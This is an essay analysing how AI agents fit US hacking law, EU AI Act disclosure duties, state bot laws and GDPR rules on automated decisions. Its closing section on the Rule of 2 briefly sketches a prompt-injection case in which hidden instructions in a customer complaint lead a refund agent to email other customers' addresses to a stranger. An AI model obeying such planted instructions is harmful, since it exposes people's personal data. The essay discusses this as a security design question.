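Suppose an office manager sets up an agent in the browser of a company computer and tells it to order toner from the usual shop whenever the printer runs low. Weeks later, at three in the morning, the agent logs in to the shop and buys some. All the numbered premises still hold, and the manager's instruction named both the goods and the shop. People have long scheduled programs to download files overnight, and it is natural to hold the person who set the schedule responsible for the download.

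It is harder to decide who intentionally accessed a site when the instruction is broad. If the manager asks the agent to keep the office equipped, it may log in to a shop that the manager has forgotten the company used. The manager can hardly be said to have accessed that shop intentionally, but that does not mean the developer did. Perplexity argued in its appeal that building a browser and automatically answering its users' prompts is not intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026). If that is right, a more autonomous agent could log in to a shop without anyone having intentionally accessed it, and the CFAA would not apply.

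This result would be tolerable in a case about toner, but less so when an agent strays into parts of a system that its principal had no right to enter, because the system's owner has suffered the kind of intrusion that Congress wanted to prevent.

### An agent with an account of its own

In another arrangement, the user tells the developer what to buy, and the developer buys it through an account it holds itself, as Perplexity once did with accounts it managed on Amazon. The user has no account to lend and may never visit the shop, so it is hard to describe the user as the one accessing the site. If the shop closes the developer's account and tells the developer to stay away, the case looks much like *Power Ventures*.

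An agent might instead register an account in the user's name. If the user asked for the account, their position is much the same as with an existing one. If the agent registers without being asked, because a shop shows prices only to account holders, the user has neither requested the account nor seen its terms. Contract law decides whether those terms bind the user. The developer may not have intended the registration either.

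The judges decided none of these cases. They limited their holding to the technology described in the filings and expressly left open whether, on a different record, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that counts as entering Amazon's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) takes this to mean that agents with more autonomy, or more direct contact with a website's servers, could still create liability.

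If two agents buy the same printer on the same instruction, the one running in a data centre may break hacking law while the one running on a laptop does not. Developers therefore have a legal reason to move the browser onto the customer's machine, whether or not this makes anyone safer.

### Amazon's case for control of its store

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves to its computers so that it can check whether they endanger customers. Agents can act inside private accounts, which contain addresses, payment details and order histories, and Comet sends screenshots from them to another company. Educated Guesswork quotes a passage of the complaint in which Amazon says its Conditions of Use already require agents to identify themselves. Amazon also argued that the Assistant may make its store worse for customers by missing the best price or delivery option.

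These concerns are reasonable, since an agent that reads a malicious product page while logged in to a customer's account could do real damage, and a shop that cannot tell agents from people will find it harder to trace what went wrong. But Amazon had little evidence that Comet had caused such harm. Judge Smith noted that only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity added that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. The judges also found the alleged damage to the shopping experience more abstract than the harms that had justified injunctions in earlier cases.

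Perplexity argues that because customers may shop on Amazon with their own accounts, they may also choose the software that helps them. It told Insurance Journal (2025) that login details stay on the user's computer and that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads". *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity later accused Amazon of trying to stifle rivals to its own AI tools. Amazon does have a large financial interest in human shoppers. TechSpot puts its advertising revenue in the previous year at $68 billion, about a tenth of the company's total revenue, and advertisers gain little from an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable printer.

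The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also supported Perplexity, urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Their concern extends well beyond shopping. If website owners could treat the use of any software they hadn't approved as hacking, visitors could face criminal penalties for going against an owner's preferences.

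That seems to be the best reason to welcome the ruling. Perplexity's case is weaker on whether agents should identify themselves, because customers can choose their own assistant without having it disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity's practical problem is that an agent that identifies itself is easy for Amazon to block. As long as Amazon combines its demand that agents identify themselves with a demand that they stay out, developers have a strong incentive to hide them.

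### What platforms can still do

The ruling against Amazon concerned two statutes, one product and a preliminary injunction, and platforms have other means of barring agents. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in writing that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

The first is contract. Judge Smith wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms of service for its users. Older terms may not fit agents well. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) quotes Amazon's ban on "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". The clause seems aimed at programs that copy prices and reviews in bulk. A shopping agent is arguably a robot, but it gathers data only as a step towards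 a purchase. An express rule on agents, such as the identification requirement Amazon cites, avoids a dispute over whether the older clause covers them.

A website's contract with its users is hard to use against a developer. Under the ruling, the customer is the one who accesses the store, and the customer has agreed to its terms, so Amazon's clearest claim is against people it wants to keep as customers. To use the terms against Perplexity, Amazon must show that Perplexity had its own agreement with Amazon or wrongfully caused customers to break theirs. Perplexity's earlier promise to keep its agents away might help Amazon show that there was such an agreement.

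*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers showed to be false. If Amazon could prove that those servers contact its store directly, the fourth premise of the August ruling would fail for Comet too.

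Platforms can also block agents technically. In August 2025 Amazon restricted agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in its robots.txt file, a public list of instructions to visiting software. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that these instructions are only advisory. In September 2026 Amazon went further and blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta maintains that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is also working to block agents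 from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot.

Platforms can block only the agents they can detect. Muse's requests come from Meta's data centres, which should make them easier to recognise than requests from a local agent, which uses the customer's own browser and connection. Colleges also had trouble detecting agents that took quizzes in Canvas. The hacking law is therefore least useful to platforms against local agents, which are also the hardest to block.

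Terms can license agents as well as ban them. GitHub's terms, for example, allow machine accounts if a human is responsible for them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible agent partners, PPC Land reports. A licence could require an agent to identify itself, protect login details and stay out of parts of an account it does not need. These conditions would address Amazon's security concerns without keeping agents out.

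Constantin quotes Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, who told Bloomberg that applications buying from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Hendrickson said food delivery apps and restaurants already work this way. The principle would also apply to Amazon, whose "Buy for Me" agent makes purchases on other shops' websites. A small shop that refuses Amazon's agent gives up some sales, but a developer that Amazon refuses loses access to one of the first places where its customers will want to shop. Amazon can therefore largely dictate the terms of any licence, including to companies whose agents compete with its own.

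## Telling people they are dealing with an AI agent

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves to its servers. A support employee who answers a shop's emails never sees that identification and needs another way to learn that software is writing for the customer. Disclosure laws began with chatbots, where the person who needs to know is the user. Users who know that a machine is answering can double-check the answer, ask for a human or decide not to mention their health.

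People who use an agent usually know it is AI. But when an office manager has an agent request a refund, the support employee who handles the request did not choose to deal with AI and may not realize they are doing so.

### The duty in Article 50(1)

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that the people concerned learn they are interacting with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

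The phrase "natural persons concerned" is important for agents because it includes people who are not users. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the duty as informing "users", which suits a chatbot but would leave out the support employee.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, the duty has four conditions. The office agent's emails to the shop meet all of them:

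- An AI system: a rule-based out-of-office reply is not one, but the agent is.
- Intended to interact: there must be a two-way exchange of information or actions. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI system may write first.
- Directly: the system itself must deal with the person. If an employee uses AI to help draft replies to customers, the customers are dealing with the employee.
- With natural persons: calls between machines don't count if nobody is meant to receive the result.

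Recommender systems fall outside the duty because people do not converse with them.

Providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious, but the guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. An internal assistant for trained staff qualifies, but the office agent does not, even if the manager is well trained, because it also writes to strangers. General awareness that such agents exist is not enough for the exception to apply.

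Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, a provider that cannot tell beforehand whether its agent will interact with people must build it to identify itself wherever such contact is "reasonably likely". The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. It should also identify itself to its principal at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, including when it relies on another AI system's output. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, by the law firm William Fry, calls this a "decisively agentic reading" of the article.

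Conventus Law thought the draft went further than the Act by extending the duty from certain contact to plausible contact. That extension seems justified, because a provider that gives its agent a mailbox intends it to write to people, even if the provider can't say to whom. Article 50(1) gives less support for a duty to name the principal, since it only requires that people learn they are interacting with AI. The guidelines are not binding, so a provider whose agent says it is AI but never mentions the company behind it could argue that it has complied with the law.

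National regulators may follow the guidelines anyway. In *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, repeats the four conditions and mentions agents in its instructions to providers.

Some notices to the principal are more useful than others. A manager gains nothing from repeated reminders that the office agent is an AI. It is more useful to learn that the shop's AI promised the refund and that no employee has confirmed it.

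### Why the principal's name matters

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with intermediaries who do not reveal whom they represent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, set out the US rules for a human agent who makes a contract with authority to do so:

| What the third party knows | Term for the principal | Who is party to the contract with the third party |
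|---|---|---|
| Who the principal is | Disclosed | The principal |
| That there is a principal, but not who | Unidentified | The principal and the agent |
| Nothing about any principal | Undisclosed | The principal and the agent |

A seller wants to know whether the buyer can pay. If the seller doesn't know who the principal is, it can judge only the agent, so the law lets the seller hold the agent to the deal. This also gives the agent a good reason to name the principal.

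Staying hidden can also disadvantage the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have expected. Suppose a human buyer acts for a company without saying so, and the company has privately told the buyer to spend no more than 300 euros. If buyers in that position can normally spend 320, the company cannot use the private limit to escape a deal at 320.

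These rules do not apply directly to software because, as Powell explains, a legal agent must be a person, and the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. But the rules do show what the support employee loses when an AI agent does not disclose its principal. If a human assistant called Sam promises to send back the old printer without naming an employer, the shop can hold Sam to the promise. If Sam is software, the shop has nobody to pursue until it finds out who was using the software. Desai and Riedl add that software does not fear liability, so the usual incentive to name the principal is also missing.

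The guidelines are therefore stricter with software than agency law is with people. A human buyer may conceal that they are acting for a wealthy client so that the seller does not raise the price, whereas an AI agent would have to disclose the client. The difference is reasonable because the human buyer is personally liable for the deal and software cannot be.

For some third parties, the principal's name matters more than the fact that they are dealing with AI. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent but not who was running it. If an agent instead sends an unlabelled email from a company's address, the recipient can identify the principal from the signature but isn't told that an AI agent sent it.

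In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) argue that computer science has neglected this "disclosure problem" because its standard model considers only the agent and whoever programs or uses it. They want developers to include disclosure when training models to be honest and harmless. In the later article, Desai and Riedl are optimistic that online commerce can enforce disclosure more reliably than the law can with people, because an agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's systems cooperate. This works when a shop sells to agents through an interface built for software. It is less convincing for browser agents, since Perplexity's Comet shopped on Amazon against Amazon's wishes, and it does not help someone who receives an email from an agent.

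An agent can also give a false name. The guidelines mention digital identity wallets, which could hold verifiable proof of an agent's identity and authority. Proposals for agent registers also address this problem.

### An email that nobody read

Suppose the office agent drafts an email demanding the refund, and the manager presses "send" without reading it. The duty to disclose still applies, just as it would if the agent had sent the email itself. Under the guidelines, disclosure is unnecessary only if people have "properly reviewed and sent" the text and are the main correspondents. The mere possibility of human review does not count.

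The provider owes this duty but doesn't know whether the manager read the email. It can have the agent put an AI label at the top of every message, which is one of the examples in the guidelines. But if the manager can delete the label after carefully reviewing the email, they can also do so without that review.

The company deploying the agent has no matching duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists what deployers must disclose: emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. A refund email is none of these. The company can therefore remove the label without breaching Article 50, even though it is the party that knows whether anyone read the email, unless it has changed the system so much that it counts as a provider.

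If the label stays, the employee can compare the agent's account of the fault with the shop's records and understand why a complaint is unusually polite or arrives in the middle of the night. But the label does not entitle the employee to a human contact. The European Commission also warns of "banner blindness", which is a real danger if most business email has the same line at the top.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. Systems from before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The shop's mail software might be able to detect such a mark, but the employee cannot see it. The guidelines do not accept an invisible mark as a substitute for telling people.

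### A form without a conversation

Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, submitted an online application for outdoor seating before Article 50 began to apply. If an agent submitted such a form now, an official might read it days later.

It is unclear whether an AI agent that submits a permit application is interacting with the official who reads it. The guidelines require an exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character", and direct interaction typically takes place in real time or close to it. A permit application does not obviously have either feature. However, the guidelines also include one-off exchanges and AI content that elicits a human response, and a permit application is meant to get a response from an official. The better reading is that the provider must ensure disclosure if an official is likely to read the form, but not if software decides the application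 without an official, because there is then nobody to inform.

Even a provider that wants to comply may find it hard, because most forms have no box for "completed by an AI agent". The agent could add a sentence to a free-text field, but the form may not have such a field, or the official may overlook the sentence. The authority that designs the form can solve this more easily than the provider, though Article 50(1) does not require the authority to do so.

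Disclosure would be useful here. An official who knew that Mona's made-up sketch of the street came from an AI would have had good reason to check it.

### An agent that talks to another agent

Suppose the shop also uses an agent. The office agent reports the broken printer to the shop's agent, which asks a warehouse worker to inspect the returned machine. The duty would not apply if the exchange stayed between the two agents, but the shop's agent contacts a person, so its provider must ensure that it identifies itself to the worker as an AI agent and names the shop as its principal.

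It is less certain whether the worker should also be told that an AI represents the customer. The guidelines extend the duty to agents that work in "complex multi-agent architectures" with other agents that deal directly with people. This wording fits a firm that has divided one job among several agents better than it fits two companies' agents that happen to meet. If the duty does cover the office agent, its provider can make it identify itself to the shop's agent but can't make the shop's agent tell the worker.

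The loss is small in this case because the worker can examine the printer and knows which employer gave the order. It would be greater if the worker had to rely on the customer's description of the fault, which an AI may have made up.

### A user who wants the agent to pose as them

If a tenant tells a personal agent to answer the landlord's messages as if the tenant were typing, the provider's duty to disclose the AI still applies because the landlord is a natural person dealing directly with the agent. Under the guidelines, the agent must also identify itself when someone asks what it is or is clearly likely to be confused. A provider that lets the tenant's instruction override this requirement has not met the standard.

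The tenant does not breach Article 50, because the Act exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50(1) would not bind a business in the tenant's place either. Disclosure therefore depends on the provider building an agent that refuses to pose as its user.

The tenant can easily get around that refusal by asking for a draft and pasting it into the chat. The landlord is then dealing with a person who used a writing tool. The tenant has to handle each message and may read it, but the landlord is no better informed. Anyone affected by an agent that hides that it is an AI can complain to the authorities, but the landlord would first have to notice it.

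### Open-source agents

Article 50 applies even to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, many of which the Act otherwise exempts. A developer who publishes a complete agent under such a licence must therefore build in disclosure. Someone who publishes only a component that is not an AI system by itself, such as a model or a software tool, does not have this duty, though the guidelines encourage them to help.

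A company that assembles such components into an agent for its own use becomes the provider. A hobbyist who does the same may also become one, since the exemption for personal use covers deployers' obligations but not providers'. The Act's drafters probably did not expect regulators to pursue hobbyists.

The disclosure rule works worst for agents whose code other people can edit, because any of them can delete the disclosure and the original developer cannot stop them. If the person who deletes it is as anonymous as MJ Rathbun's operator was, a regulator will have trouble finding anyone to fine.

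### Disclosure laws in US states

California's bot law binds the person who uses the software. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to communicate online with someone in California through a bot if the user:

- intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity
- does so in order to deceive them knowingly about the content of the communication
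- wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or influence a vote

All three elements must be present, and a user who discloses the bot is not liable. The law took effect in July 2019. Steptoe's *No Bots About It* explains that it was partly a response to election interference, such as Twitter bots that posted fake news. The wording suits that problem because someone who runs hundreds of bots posing as voters intends to deceive.

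The law suits agents badly. If the office agent decides on its own to sign its emails "Sam from purchasing", it misleads the support employee, but the manager never intended that. It is also hard to describe demanding a refund as encouraging a purchase or sale. The definition of a bot is another problem, because it concerns accounts whose activity is "not the result of a person". The manager and the agent may share a mailbox, and the agent's emails are arguably the result of the manager's instruction. The law could still apply to someone who orders an agent to pose as a human seller and lie about a product. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), a bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025.

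California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, applies regardless of intent. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the operator of a companion chatbot platform to give clear notice if a reasonable person interacting with the chatbot would take it for a human. The law covers systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes chatbots used solely for customer service or business operations, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), so it does not cover an office agent.

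The case is less clear for a personal agent that chats with its owner every evening and also runs errands. The notice duty refers to a "person interacting with" the chatbot, not to its user, so a stranger who received an email from such an agent could argue that they were owed a notice. But the law's safety rules concern users, especially those who express suicidal thoughts, and legislators were probably not thinking of other people the agent might contact.

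By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). In *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, the law firm Wiley writes that New York, Washington and Connecticut require a notice at the start of an interaction and another every three hours, though New York does not require more than one a day. This schedule suits long conversations with one person, so it does little for forty people who each receive one email from an agent.

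Maine and Utah have broader rules for consumer dealings, which Wiley also compares. Applied to the office agent's email to the shop's support employee, the five laws come out as follows:

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Does it cover the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | The system deals directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | Yes |
| California, bots | Person using the bot | They intend to deceive in order to promote a sale or sway a vote | Hardly ever |
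| California, companion chatbots | Platform operator | A reasonable person would take the companion for a human | No |
| Maine | Business using the chatbot | A reasonable consumer could take it for a human | Probably not |
| Utah | Business using the AI | A consumer clearly asks, or the AI handles a higher-risk matter in a regulated occupation | Probably not |

Maine's and Utah's rules protect consumers, so they are written for businesses that use AI to deal with customers. The printer errand reverses those roles, because the customer uses the AI and the shop's employee deals with it. Maine's rule would fit well if the shop used an agent to answer a private customer. The exclusions in companion laws have a similar effect. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, excludes systems used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, according to National Law Review's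 *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). This spares ordinary business software from rules about emotional dependence, but it also excludes most agents that write to strangers at work.

### How many agents identify themselves

The best available count of agents that disclose they are AI predates Article 50. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of the agents, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only three agents supported watermarks on the media they generate.

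The paper's summary of this finding, that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default, is stronger than the evidence. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents' entries. An agent may well introduce itself as an AI even if its documentation doesn't mention this. The missing documentation is still a problem, because a company that wants to use one of these agents cannot find out beforehand what the agent will tell the people it contacts.

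The index also records how agents appear to websites. Seven publish stable identifying strings and internet addresses that a site can check. Six use strings resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser, and residential or local connections, so that they look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm their origin. Staufer concludes in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell people, legitimate agents and data-collecting bots apart. This is slightly too pessimistic, since sites can check seven of the agents, but it fairly describes the others. A person who receives an email from an agent sees none of these signals.

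Thirteen of the 30 agents are enterprise platforms, where businesses build or configure agents for their own work. Staufer and colleagues report that these platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people about the AI. Under Article 50(1), a provider cannot pass this duty to the customer, because the provider must ensure that people are informed no matter who deploys the system.

But the customer may itself be the provider. The guidelines treat the vendor as the provider if the customer uses the product without needing to modify it, and the customer as the provider if it develops an interactive system for its own use. HubSpot's Breeze falls between these cases, since customers create agents by filling in templates and decide which actions need approval. If such an agent writes to the support employee without identifying itself, either HubSpot or its customer may be at fault, depending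 on how much of the agent the customer built. The employee has no way of knowing which one is at fault, and may not know which company the customer is.

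## Automated decisions about people under data protection law

Data protection law sometimes entitles people to an answer from a human when software has made an important decision about them. A notice that an email comes from an AI agent does not give the recipient this right. In the EU, the right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The typical case at the time was a bank's computer turning down a loan application.

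The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how a decision affects the person, whereas the AI Act's high-risk list depends on what the vendor built its software to do. Article 22 can therefore protect the thirty applicants whom the inbox agent rejected, even though that agent is probably not subject to the high-risk duties.

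### What counts as an automated decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. No human played a meaningful part in it. An employee who clicks "confirm" without looking does not count.
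3. The decision has a legal effect, such as ending a contract, or a similarly significant one.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), takes its test for whether a decision is significant from guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017. The decision must be able to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or, in extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them. An agent that searches for events and sends employees suggestions based on their stated interests does not make such a decision.

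A controller may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that organisations could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Negotiations were still at an early stage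 in March.

### The rules in the UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* describes the change as relaxing the ban in favour of safeguards, transparency and individual rights. California's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and its rules are the most specific about what a human must do for a decision to fall outside them.

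| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, but restrictions on using sensitive data | Permission with advance notice and a right to opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human |
| Human part that takes a decision outside the rule | A meaningful one, according to regulators' guidelines | A meaningful one, according to the statute | Someone who can interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result |
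| Decisions covered | Legal or similarly significant effects | The same | Finance, housing, education, employment and health care |
| Date | Since May 2018 | Since February 2026 | In force since January 2026; businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027 |

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, consulted from 31 March to 29 May on draft guidance to the new rules (ICO, 2026). Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future of agentic* applies the draft to agents and finds the same three conditions as in the EU.

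Organisations can meet all three conditions without noticing. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports an ICO finding that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Employers that buy a tool for scoring applicants at least know they have one. The mistake is easier to make with an agent, because a company that asks it to tidy the inbox may never think about automated decisions.

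### A refund in forty steps

Suppose the shop uses an agent too, and has instructed it to settle refund requests and stop abuse. A freelance photographer asks for a refund on a faulty printer. (The small company from the earlier examples could not rely on Article 22 here, because the article protects people, not companies.) The agent takes forty steps:

| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–14 | Reads the complaint, old emails and the order history, and finds four refunds within a year |
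| 15 | Flags the photographer for possible refund abuse |
| 16–21 | Compares the address and payment card with those on other accounts |
| 22 | Pauses the account, which holds €180 in store credit |
| 23–39 | Exchanges messages with the photographer and asks for proof of the fault |
| 40 | Refuses the refund and closes the complaint |

The pause is the clearest candidate for a decision because it is the first step that changes anything for the photographer. But the agent had largely determined the outcome at step 15, when it raised the flag.

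The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar sequence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated credit scores that lenders used, and argued that only the lenders made decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, applicants would have had to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

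By the same reasoning, the flag would be a decision even if an employee paused the account, provided that the employee followed the flag more or less automatically. If the agent both raises the flag and pauses the account, it matters less which step counts as the decision, because the shop is the controller throughout. It makes most sense to treat steps 15 to 22 as one decision and the refusal as another. If every step had to be significant by itself, a company could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work into small enough steps.

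Whether the pause is significant depends partly on what happens later. A two-hour pause hardly matters to someone who can buy ink elsewhere, but a month-long one probably does if the photographer cannot use the credit and has wedding pictures to print. The agent cannot predict at step 22 how long the pause will last, so the shop should apply the safeguards to every pause that could turn out to be long.

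The refusal is harder to classify. If the printer is faulty, consumer or contract law may entitle the photographer to a refund whatever the agent writes, so the refusal arguably has no legal effect. Many customers will give up after reading it, but a single lost refund may still be too small to count as significant.

California's rules would probably not cover any of this, because shopping is not one of the listed fields. They could apply if the agent cut off an instalment plan, which counts as a financial service.

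### Whether setting the goal counts as involvement

The manager's instruction to stop abuse does not count as human involvement in the decision about the photographer's account, even if the manager argues that the agent only carried out that instruction. The UK statute requires meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision", and the manager had never heard of the photographer. California's test excludes the manager even more clearly because it requires a person to review the output, which did not exist when the manager gave the instruction. If setting a goal were enough, almost no decision would be solely automated, because people set the goals of nearly every system.

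The manager has a better argument if the instruction was precise, for example to pause any account with more than three refunds in a year, because the agent then only has to count. Anthropic's usage policy makes an exception for such fixed rules, but Article 22 does not, and automated lending has always relied on fixed rules. A precise rule does help the photographer, who can point out that one of the four refunds was for a parcel the shop had sent to the wrong address.

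Supplying facts for a decision does not make a person part of making it. If the agent asks a warehouse worker to inspect the printer, the worker has no say in whether the account is paused. A manager who approves the pause might count as human involvement in the decision, depending on the quality of the review.

### Explaining and reversing the pause

The photographer can ask the shop for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this involves in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The controller must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help.

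That works well for a credit score, which someone can recalculate with a higher income. An agent may take a different route each time, and the AEPD lists non-repeatable behaviour among the traits that make agents hard to manage. The shop could run the case twenty times with three earlier refunds instead of four and count the pauses, but this would show how the agent tends to behave, not what happened to the photographer. Asking the agent for its reasons only produces new text, which may be wrong.

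The shop therefore needs a record, made at the time of the decision, of the agent's instructions, the data it read and the tools it called. But a log of forty steps holds a lot of personal data, some of it about people who have nothing to do with the refund. The AEPD warns against keeping such data for too long and expects organisations to build logs and memories so that people can exercise their rights over the data in them.

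Human review also has to cover more than it did with a loan application. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO asks organisations to consider how people can intervene meaningfully in an agent's decisions. If an employee lifts the pause but leaves the flag in the agent's memory, the agent may treat the photographer's next complaint as suspicious too. The AEPD wants designers to plan from the start how to reverse certain actions. The shop can restore the account and delete the flag, but it can no longer print last Saturday's wedding pictures on time.

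### Data collected for something else

Article 22 covers only significant decisions, but the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which UK law shares, affects almost everything an agent does with personal data. An organisation must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways that are incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. For example, a shop that collects an address to deliver a printer can't freely use it to estimate the customer's income.

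Using an agent does not by itself breach this principle. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that replaces the administrator who books its travel with its own agent. If the agent consults the same services as the administrator did, the processing stays the same. The AEPD adds that using an agent is never a purpose in itself, so an organisation still has to say what it needs the data for.

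An agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar and payment data is a harder case. Suppose the office agent searches the mailbox for the printer's receipt and finds an employee's request for time off for medical treatment. The calendar shows a weekly appointment, and an expense claim shows a taxi to a hospital. The company had a proper reason to hold each record. A month later, the manager asks the agent who could take on an urgent project, and it leaves this employee off the list.

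The agent has now used data about leave, appointments and expenses to allocate work, and has inferred something about the employee's health. A human assistant with the same access could do the same, but the company could ask the assistant about it. With the agent, the manager sees only a list of names and has no reason to ask. The company should tell the employee before using the data for a new purpose, but it can't do so if nobody notices that the purpose has changed.

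Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026), a summary of the ICO's January report on agents, notes that organisations should not define purposes broadly just because agents do open-ended work. That seems right, since a purpose such as "running the office" would place no real limit on what the agent does with the data. A better solution to the problem is to divide the agent's access and memory by task, as the AEPD recommends, so that what it reads while looking for a receipt is not available when it assigns projects. This makes the agent less useful, because much of the appeal of a general office agent is that it can combine information from different places.

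Sometimes an agent can do the job with less data. If it needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, it can ask the organiser instead of downloading the list. The AEPD gives this example and points out that the same choice exists when a human does the work. It also sees some advantages in agents, which could remove unnecessary personal details before a human reviewer sees a file.

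### Spain's Rule of 2

The AEPD's guidance includes a rule of thumb for security, the Rule of 2. It began in 2021 as a rule for browser software, and Meta and others have adapted it for agents. An agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

- process input that the organisation does not control, such as incoming email
- access sensitive information
- take actions automatically

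The shop's refund agent does all three. A stranger could send a complaint with hidden instructions that lead the agent to look up other customers' addresses and email them to the stranger. To comply with the rule, the shop could have an employee approve the agent's actions, which takes time. It could instead keep personal data away from the agent, but then the agent cannot check the order history. Or it could restrict the agent to verified information, but then the agent cannot read complaints.

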